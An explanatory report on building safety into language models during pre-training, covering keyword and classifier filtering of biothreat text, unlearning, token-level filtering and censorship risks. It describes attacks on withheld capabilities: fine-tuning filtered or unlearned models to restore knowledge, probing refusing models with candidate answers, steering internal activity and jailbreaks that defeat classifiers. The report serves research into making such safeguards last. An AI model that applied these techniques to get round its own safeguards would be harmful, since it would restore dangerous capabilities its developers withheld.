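# Building safety into language models during pre-training: data filtering, architecture changes and training objectives

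## What is pre-training, and what can be changed in it for safety?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of building one, the network learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers and program code. It picks up grammar, facts and programming skill this way, along with whatever else the text contains, including racial abuse and virology laboratory techniques. In later phases, together called post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Most safety work has focused on post-training, but researchers are increasingly studying how much developers could do during pre-training by changing what text the network learns from, where in the network knowledge can be stored, or what the training rewards.

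### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The five larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the network's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest of the six models has about one billion parameters and the largest about 379 billion.

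Training compares each prediction with the token that really came next. For a text of *T* tokens, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for all the parameters together and the expression after the logarithm is the probability that the network gave to the actual token, having read everything before it. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A network that spread its bets evenly over 250,624 tokens would have a loss of about 12.4. Small differences count for more than they seem to: a rise of 0.1 means that the network gives the right token, on average, about a tenth less probability than before.

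The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. The formula does not include whether a text is true, legal or kind, so a paragraph on growing a pathogen counts the same as one on baking bread.

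The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its developers then continued with the same loss on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material (long documents, reasoning, code, examples of following instructions) while lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. This last phase is called mid-training, or annealing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training that mixes specialised text with general text and is shorter than the phase before it and longer than the one after. *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on improving mid-training, characterises it by better data and a falling learning rate, as in *K2-Horizon*. Since the loss does not change, it makes sense to treat mid-training as the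 last part of pre-training. A developer who wants to keep a subject out of the model has to check the text used in both phases.

In post-training, the K2 developers trained five copies of the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. They then merged the copies and trained the result on demonstrations of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Refusal training also happens during post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another model, whose developers trained one copy for safety alone and another for skill, then taught a single model to imitate both.

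### Why researchers look upstream

The case for addressing safety during pre-training rests on the limits of post-training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that models acquire capabilities more or less indiscriminately in pre-training, and that post-training only draws them out in a form people can use. If that is right, a model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge and has only learned to withhold it. Anyone who has the weights can undo that training, and anyone can get the weights if they are openly published.

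Unlearning methods aim to remove the knowledge itself after a model has been trained. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested several of these methods on harmless subjects. In one experiment, they trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 on the test. They then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers and asked the refusing models whether each candidate was correct, yes or no. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it out 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model, which showed that the facts had survived. An attacker would have gained little from this method, however, because a majority vote of the small model did just as well over all 159 questions.

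In their second test, they tried to remove a skill, writing programs in the language Perl. They used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the network's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random direction while keeping its activity on other subjects steady. Editing a single network layer cut the model's success rate on Perl problems by more than half without much harm to similar languages. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of the loss in all five runs. Editing all the layers at once often damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, before its ability to write Perl. Proud and Fram suspect that pre-training is part of the cause, because it spreads related concepts over shared parameters, which makes it hard to remove one without harming the others. Their models were small by current standards and their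 subjects were stand-ins, so the result does not prove that unlearning must fail. It does show that a model's refusal to answer, or even its failure on a test, is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from its weights.

Intervening during pre-training has disadvantages. A developer must decide before training begins what to withhold, and testing a different choice means training another model. A company that keeps its weights private also has other defences, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, though Rathi and Radford point out that jailbreaks requiring little effort defeat these as well. Changing the weights can make a capability harder to obtain but not unreachable because, as Proud and Fram concede, an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch.

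### Three layers of intervention

A single training step has three places where a developer can interfere. In simplified form it reads

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \; m \odot \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x), \qquad x \sim D$$

Here *D* is the collection of text, *x* is a sample from it, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. The mask *m* has a one for each parameter that *x* may change and a zero for the rest, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In ordinary training, *m* is all ones and *L* is the next-token loss.

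Data interventions change *D*, the text the model reads. Architecture interventions use *m* or the shape of the network itself to control which parameters may store what. Objective interventions replace or supplement *L*, so that training minimises something other than plain prediction error.

OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* includes all three in the team's work, as data curation strategies, "safe-by-design architectures" and "safety-oriented loss functions". One stated goal is to create "safer priors" in pre-training and mid-training, meaning a starting point that makes later alignment easier. The advertisement is evidence of what OpenAI wants to investigate, but not of what went into its models. Developers' disclosures about finished models mostly concern data and usually give little detail. Beam's developers filtered for sexual content, personal information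 and duplicates, and left detection of individual harms for the future. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none of them gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the effect.

The layers overlap more than the formula suggests. Loss masking lets the model read a token without being trained to predict it, so the developer makes a decision about data through the loss. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag into unsafe passages, which changes the text but serves the purpose of a training objective, since it aims to teach the model a distinction it can act on later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient masking, which changes only the training rule, to reserve part of an otherwise standard network for one subject.

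*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, divides training-time interventions differently, into changes to data, changes to architecture, and steering of the network's internal activity during fine-tuning. It has no category for the loss, but it does count gradient routing, the method from which gradient masking was developed, as architecture. This report classes each method by what its designers mean to control, regardless of which part of the code implements it. Loss masking therefore counts as a data change because it determines what the model learns from, while warning tags count as a change to the objective and gradient masking as a change to the architecture.

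Some methods belong to two layers under any convention. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) remove medical documents from the training text and then use some of them for suppression, which means occasional training steps that make such text less likely under the model. They reason that filtering alone gives the model no signal about how to behave on the missing subject, so its behaviour there is a by-product of the remaining text. When such a method works well, it may be unclear which of its two parts produced the result.

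### Withholding a capability and shaping a propensity

Developers have two aims at this stage. They may want to withhold a capability, so that the model cannot explain how to make a virus more transmissible, however cleverly someone asks. They may also want to shape a propensity, so that the model tends not to write racist jokes or fraudulent emails even though it could. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects the two differently, because precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas toxicity and a willingness to go along with harmful requests don't require such knowledge. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile otherwise conflicting results.

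The two aims also need different evidence. A model lacks a capability only if nobody can get it out of the model, so a model's failure on a test means little until someone has tried hard to make it pass. Proud and Fram therefore define success as keeping performance on the unwanted subject below a threshold under the strongest attack within a given budget and the most revealing question format. No team can try every attack, so such an experiment can only give a lower bound on how much of the capability is recoverable.

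A claim about propensity is a claim about how often a model does something over some range of requests and, ideally, whether that rate persists after ordinary later training. Evidence about propensity cannot replace evidence about capability, or vice versa. A model may refuse every question about a subject it knows well, as the geography models did, and a model that lacks the knowledge may comply and produce nonsense.

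### How researchers measure the results

The measure that takes the least compute is the next-token loss on text that the model did not see in training. Researchers compute it separately for the target domain, which the model should not learn, and the retained domain, which is everything it should still learn. Many papers call these the forget set and the retain set. A good intervention raises the loss on the target domain and does not change the loss on the retained domain. Small models cannot do much that is dangerous, so experiments often use a harmless proxy as the target. Rathi and Radford use medicine, with PubMed articles as test text, and treat biology as the closest retained domain, with articles from the preprint server bioRxiv. They also convert loss into compute by estimating how little training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same medical loss.

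Loss can be a misleading measure. Loss masking acts directly on the loss, which makes the method look more effective than it is, so Rathi and Radford also test with exam questions and free-form answers. Deleting part of a network can also inflate the average loss by making a few words extremely improbable. To avoid this, Shilov and colleagues recalibrated the output probabilities in one experiment. In another, they examined the loss on each token to confirm that the damage was spread across many tokens.

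The usual test of biological knowledge is WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions written by subject experts on topics such as dual-use virology and viral vectors. The questions are fairly harmless. They test factual knowledge close to the dangerous kind, but not the practical skill an attack would need. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance just by learning how people write exams. They made two stricter versions. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

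Propensity studies mostly report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. The rate depends on which requests the researchers choose, who or what judges the replies, and when it is measured. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measured it after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics problems. This is a sensible precaution because businesses routinely fine-tune models on their own data, and even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training.

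Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning needed to give a model a capability that its developer withheld or removed. To measure it, researchers fine-tune the model on text from the target domain and count the tokens until its loss on such text matches that of a model whose developers withheld nothing. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology text to undo gradient masking, 85 million to undo a simple filter and 13 million to undo RMU. Glarou and Jaggi, who let the attacker use whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest, needed only about 0.1 million tokens of medical text to undo filtering in their largest model. The two teams used different subjects, corpora and attack settings, and their figures for filtering differ several hundredfold, so such counts are comparable only within one experiment. O'Brien and colleagues instead fixed the budget at about 300 million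 tokens and measured how far the model's WMDP-Bio score rose.

The cost of any of these counts to a real attacker is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for very little money. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text on the dangerous subject. Assembling the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only harmless approximations of dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000.

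## How is dangerous knowledge filtered out of the training text?

Filtering for safety means finding documents that contain unwanted knowledge and removing them before training starts. A training corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, and running a large language model over all of them is expensive. The most detailed public account of how to filter at this scale is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They built a filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon, trained several models from scratch on the filtered text, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

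### A keyword list and a classifier

The team started with papers that experts had sorted when they made the WMDP-Bio test, 24,453 on the target domain and 66,360 on general biology. They gave 15,231 of the target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it to list the technical terms in each paper that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then asked it whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept the relevant terms for which the target papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences, which left 6,178. Some are quite specific, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others, such as "microcephaly", "T4 DNA ligase" and "immunosuppressive therapies", are everyday terms in medicine and laboratory work.

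Looking up words takes little computation and needs no graphics processors (GPUs). A program checked each of the 410 million pre-training documents against the list and accepted any with fewer than two of the terms. This step accepted 91.58% of the pre-training documents and 90.64% of the mid-training documents without further checks.

In the two-stage version of the filter, the remaining documents go to a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that scores text instead of generating it. They fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them from the target domain. A training set of only scientific papers would have been narrow, because the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those three forms, and added about 75,000 real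 web documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter excludes the whole document if any chunk scores high.

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold above which a document is excluded. O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless text to letting target text through, so they set theirs at 0.0105, which excluded documents with an estimated chance of little more than 1% of belonging to the target domain. This removed about 5% of the mid-training documents, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

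A filtered corpus is smaller than the original and contains less science, and either difference could lower a model's scores for reasons unrelated to the missing subject. The team therefore trained every model on 550 billion tokens, using some text twice for the filtered models. In mid-training, they also replaced the removed text with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

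The paper focuses on two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the keyword list and deletes every document with two or more keyword matches. It removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The weak filter works the same way in pre-training but adds the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The two versions differ only in the last 50 billion tokens, so calling them "strong" and "weak" exaggerates the difference.

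Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the text took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model, and about half of those operations were used to generate synthetic documents for training the classifier. The weak filter took 0.61%. The overhead was proportionally larger in machine time. The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one model. But a developer needs to filter a corpus only once for any number of models, and the computation required depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it.

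### How many of the removed documents belonged to the target domain?

Recall and precision describe a filter's label noise. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of caught documents that belong to the target domain. On the experts' labelled papers, the keyword list had 98% recall and 58% precision. When the team added web documents to the test, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%.

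Precision on the open web is probably much lower, because it depends on how common the target domain is. If a share *b* of all documents belongs to the target domain, and the filter catches a share *r* of those (its recall) and wrongly catches a share *f* of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In the labelled collection, the share of documents in the target domain, *b*, was more than a third. Suppose instead that a developer has 100,000 documents, of which 1% are in the target domain, and a filter with 98% recall and a false-positive rate of 7.5%. The filter catches 980 of the 1,000 target documents and misses 20. It also wrongly catches 7,425 of the 99,000 others. Fewer than 12% of the 8,405 documents it removes are therefore true hits. Although the filter wrongly removes only a small share of the harmless documents, they make up most of what it removes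 because there are so many of them.

In the same invented example, suppose that a classifier reviews the 8,405 documents as a second stage, confirming 95% of the true hits and clearing 80% of the false ones. The developer now removes 2,416 documents, of which 931 are true hits, so precision rises to 39%. The number of target documents missed also rises, from 20 to 69. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a model can learn from the 49 additional documents, which precision and recall do not measure.

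O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* filters on the training corpus, since this would have required labelling a great many documents, but they expect that false positives were common. Of the few documents they looked at that the weak filter had removed from the mid-training text, some were plausible hits, such as a study of gene regulation in patients with hepatitis B. Others were a news item about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. The classifier had been trained only on English, which may explain why it also rejected a set of French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring.

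### What the filtered models still knew

The models each had 6.9 billion parameters and identical training except for the text. The table gives their scores in per cent. The two middle columns show the stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, on which guessing scores 25%. MMLU is an exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

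| Filter in pre-training | Filter in mid-training | Strict multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Keywords | Keywords (the strong filter) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (the weak filter) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 57.37 |
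| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 56.22 |

All four filtered models scored close to chance when they had to rate each answer separately. On multiple choice, they lost between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Their general scores barely fell. The weak filter even appears to have raised the average, but nearly all of that gain comes from one reading test whose scores varied a good deal between models, so it would be unwise to conclude that filtering makes models better.

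The filtered models could not recognise a correct answer on its own, but they did better than chance on multiple choice, partly because some questions give away their answers. The strict version of the test leaves out 405 of these questions, almost a third of the total. On those 405, the unfiltered model scored 73%, the strongly filtered model 49% and the weakly filtered model 57%. On the full test, the two filtered models scored 40% and 41%. Much of that score may reflect skill at taking exams rather than biology that the filter left in the model.

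A filtered model might also fail because the filter removed so many exam-like documents that the model never learned the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that they had first screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the strict multiple-choice questions and the gap between them stayed the same, so missing knowledge is the more likely cause of the gap.

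These models are weak by current standards. The team trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. It scored 43% on the strict multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 65%. A more capable model might infer more of the missing subject from related science that the filter left in, but these experiments cannot show how much.

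### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

*Deep Ignorance* also tested how well its models resist tampering. To imitate an attacker who has downloaded the weights, the team fine-tuned each model on the collection of papers that the writers of the WMDP-Bio test had drawn questions from. Each attack went through the papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps, and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The team ran four attacks on each model. Two updated all the parameters, and two used LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

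The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but finished noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered model. A model trained on everything and then given one of the best available post-training defences returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke that defence, while the filtered models' scores did not change. In earlier research, defences usually failed within a few hundred steps, and none of the earlier attacks that O'Brien and colleagues compared ran for more than 3,000.

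One form of tampering worked surprisingly well. Adjusting the filtered models' internal activity while they answered questions raised their multiple-choice scores. But the attack failed when the models rated each answer separately, so the team suspects it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this resistance from robustness. They hope that a filtered model will hold out against attackers who have little good training text, but do not expect it to hold out against unlimited amounts. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 0.1 million tokens to undo filtering, which suggests some caution even about that hope. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Glarou and Jaggi counted filtering as undone once the model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical text, which may happen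 long before it can answer expert questions. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* also used one learning rate throughout, rather than the fastest that an attacker could find. O'Brien and colleagues say that they tuned their attacks as well as they could, but that stronger ones probably exist.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because filtered models can still use information in the prompt. For example, a model trained without virology texts may be able to answer questions about a virology paper it has been given.

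### An attempt to teach false biology

Adding false information to the training text might make a model harder to misuse than filtering alone would, because an attacker would have to correct the errors as well as fill the gaps. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, rewrite the target papers in two ways. In one version, it changed names, numbers and technical terms while keeping the text plausible to a layperson. In the other, it replaced the content with a jumble of high-school cell biology, so that a passage on anthrax would keep the word "anthrax" but be wrong about everything else. The team added these documents to the mid-training text of filtered models.

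Training on the false documents didn't work. On multiple-choice tests, the models took slightly longer to learn the real subject during a fine-tuning attack. In the other tests, the false documents were more likely to raise a model's score than to lower it, which is odd because they shouldn't teach correct biology. The team suggests that the documents may have made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better on exam questions. It also suggests that, because Claude rewrote each paper separately, the model had no consistent false account to learn. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier implanted particular false beliefs with synthetic documents, so the problem may be how this team wrote the documents rather than the idea itself.

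### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested filtering on a broader subject, weapons of mass destruction. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set out to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They began by comparing classifiers that differed greatly in cost:

- a list of dangerous names, which scores a document by how densely they occur in it;
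- fastText, a simple statistical model that looks at words and pairs of words;
- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, given written rules about what counts as harmful;
- a "canary" model that has been trained on harmful text or shown examples of it, and flags any document that it predicts much better than an ordinary model does.

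The team had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude without refusal training. They scored every classifier except the list of names by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Scanning the whole corpus with Claude would have been too expensive, so the team used the small model, and also tried adding either Claude or the list of names as a further check.

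Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, drawing the filtered set from a larger pool so that both had the same number of examples. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Claude produced the classifier with the best F1 but made the filter worse, and the filtered model did slightly better on the CBRN questions than the unfiltered one. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used in the test, and that harm may be harder to define in written rules than to convey through labelled examples. In either case, a classifier's score on a convenient test set does not reliably predict what a model will learn from the text that passes the filter.

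With the small fine-tuned model as the only filter, accuracy on the CBRN questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction. A drop of 2.9 points does not look like a third of anything until one allows for guessing, which alone would score about 25%. The unfiltered model was therefore 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above, and

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

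which means that a third of the measurable knowledge had gone. The calculation is reasonable, but it makes a large percentage out of a small difference. Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points, which puts the relative reduction anywhere between about 28% and 39%. The unfiltered model also knew little about the subject to begin with. On the same scale, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced performance on the full WMDP-Bio test by 42%, but the models, the corpora and the range of subjects all differed.

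At the threshold that produced this result, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. At other thresholds, the mathematics results were noisy, and overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed chemistry and biology. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge. They also did not disclose the size of the models or the share of documents removed.

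### What developers disclose about released models

Both experiments used models built for research. For the models that people actually use, the public record consists mostly of single sentences.

OpenAI has been filtering for CBRN content since at least 2024. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists CBRN among the things its classifiers screened for, along with sexual abuse of children, hateful content and violence. The card describes filtering as an additional layer of defence and says that most of OpenAI's effective measures came after pre-training, because a filter cannot deal with harms that depend on context. A year later, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b and said it had reused the GPT-4o filters, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI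 cut several biology datasets by about half. This is one of the few figures that any large developer has published, but the paper does not name the datasets or say how much the filters removed from the rest.

OpenAI also attacked its own model before releasing it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used its own training infrastructure to train the larger model to browse the web and fine-tune it on biological-risk data from human experts. The fine-tuned model did not reach the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. This test did not measure the filter's contribution, which would have required OpenAI to train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text and attack it in the same way.

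Other developers have disclosed less. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pre-training data for a family of open-weight models, with the aim of reducing harmful output, but does not state how much data was removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also omits this figure for the filtering described in the previous section.

The documents for the leading laboratories' 2026 models are no more specific. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among its methods of cleaning and filtering data, but doesn't name the subjects the classifiers detect. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, published under the European Union's AI Act, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributes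 part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of the pre-training data, which suggests that the company now selects this data to shape how the model tends to behave as well as to withhold knowledge.

Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI and a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, says companies avoid describing their training data because rivals could learn from it and rights holders could sue (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said of filtering. Some of the secrecy also has a safety rationale, because publishing everything a filter removed would make dangerous material easier for an attacker to find. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed text for that reason, even though it contained only proxy material. But a developer could publish the share of text removed, the precision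 of the classifier and the scores of a model trained without the filter without helping anyone build a weapon.

### Does filtering throw away useful science?

Much of what a filter for dangerous biology removes is also useful to people who develop vaccines, track outbreaks or treat infections. Some of this loss is accidental. The weak filter removed papers on Crohn's disease and transplant rejection, as well as an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. Better classifiers should reduce such errors, which O'Brien and colleagues regard as a solvable engineering problem.

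Even a better classifier cannot prevent the loss of knowledge within the target domain. WMDP-Bio includes questions about viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy, and about the genetics of influenza. A filter that works as intended produces a model that can only guess at the answers, which makes it a poor assistant to a virologist. Someone has to decide where the boundary lies, and *Deep Ignorance* avoids that decision by using an existing test to define the target.

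Supporters of filtering can reply that the damage outside the target domain is small. MMLU scores fell by less than two points even when the strong filter removed a twelfth of all documents. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who came to think that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. Anthropic's experiment also found little damage on ordinary chemistry and biology questions. However, these tests mainly measure textbook knowledge. They cannot show whether a filtered model would be less helpful with a research problem in immunology, which neither team tried to measure.

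A developer could also give trusted users access to the filtered knowledge. A filtered model can still use documents it is given, so a company could let verified researchers connect it to a database of dual-use papers and deny everyone else that access. This works only if the company keeps control of the weights, because anyone who has them can supply their own papers. A simpler arrangement is to train on everything and vary the safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two have the same weights, but Fable, which is publicly available, has extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. This approach leaves the full knowledge in the weights, where a jailbreak or a theft could expose it. The choice therefore depends on how much a developer trusts its other defences, which provide very little protection once a model's weights are published.

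### Could the same tools serve censorship?

A filter that can remove virology from the training text can also remove accounts of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods in general are dual-use and that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. They rank pre-training filtering as the hardest of these methods to misuse, because it requires access to the whole training process, a lot of computing power and considerable expertise. They also consider it the most thorough. A model cannot report an event that was missing from its training text unless someone supplies the information later.

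Ball and Hackemann give evidence that this is already happening. According to press reports they cite, Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information from the training data and compiling lists of sensitive keywords, much like the first stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship can also spread to models without any developer intending it. Western models have been found to censor their answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to state censorship of the Chinese text available for training.

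Tamper resistance strengthens the objection, because it would make filtering attractive to a dictatorship as well as useful against terrorists. Ball and Hackemann describe an argument that jailbreaks help safeguard freedom, like the private networks people use to get around internet blocks. If a government has only trained a model to refuse certain questions, a determined user may still get an answer. If the developer filtered the facts out, the model can't supply them, and fine-tuning them back in requires skill, hardware and a collection of forbidden texts.

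Safety research may add only modestly to this danger. Governments censored text by keyword long before language models existed, and a government that dislikes a foreign model can ban it, as China has done. Filtering also has the same weakness for a censor as for a safety team, since a model with access to uncensored documents can answer from them. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would make it easier for criminals and terrorists to harm people.

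Ball and Hackemann ask instead for openness about what developers have suppressed, competition among providers so that users can switch, and better ways to check a model from outside. Current practice falls furthest short on openness. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose information about training methods and data to the authorities. The public learns less. In its published summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI says only that it filtered the training text for quality and safety. Outside checks would not depend on a company's cooperation, but the existing tests for suppressed information cover narrow areas such as Chinese censorship and historical figures. Ball and Hackemann call for new tests that cover political contexts worldwide.

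## Is it better to filter single tokens than whole documents?

A document filter must keep or remove a whole text, even if only one paragraph concerns the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy for such a subject and measured how much of it appeared in each document of a large collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many short medical passages behind.

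A model can learn from such passages if there are enough of them. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and the model learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford propose filtering individual tokens instead, so that a page on hydroponic farming might lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep everything else.

### What is left for the model to learn

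They tried two variants, both of which exclude medical tokens from the training loss. Loss masking leaves these tokens in the text, while token removal replaces each one with a placeholder. For example, a village newsletter might contain the sentence "The baker took penicillin for pneumonia and reopened the shop on Monday", in which a classifier marks "penicillin for pneumonia" as medical.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
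|---|---|---|
| Document filter, newsletter kept | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Document filter, newsletter removed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | "The baker took" and "and reopened the shop on Monday" |
| Token removal | "The baker took ■ ■ ■ and reopened the shop on Monday" | "The baker took" and "and reopened the shop on Monday" |

A document filter would probably keep the newsletter, and the model would get some practice at naming a disease that penicillin treats. With loss masking it gets no such practice, but it still uses the medical words as context for what the baker did next. From many sentences like this, it could learn that people who take penicillin tend to recover. With token removal, it can learn only that the baker took something and went back to work. In both variants the loss is

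$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} k_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c_t)$$

where *k* is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and *c* is the preceding text. Loss masking leaves *c* intact, while token removal puts placeholders in it.

A model can learn about words that it is never trained to produce. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts about fictitious authors and masked the loss on the authors' names. When asked about the authors by name, the model gave fully correct answers 20.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a model trained on every token and 3.5% for the original model. Yet only 4.1% of its answers contained an author's name, compared with 34.3% with ordinary training. This fits Wang and colleagues' aim of building models that understand risky text without producing it,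 but a developer who wants to withhold a subject altogether has reason to prefer removing the tokens to masking their loss.

### How to label the tokens

Whether the word "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security depends on the words around it, so a keyword list won't do. Nor did Rathi and Radford have a collection of text with every medical token marked. They made one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, each active on relatively few tokens. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. The labelling had three steps:

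1. They took a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and had Claude models describe each feature and decide whether the description was medical. After they dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
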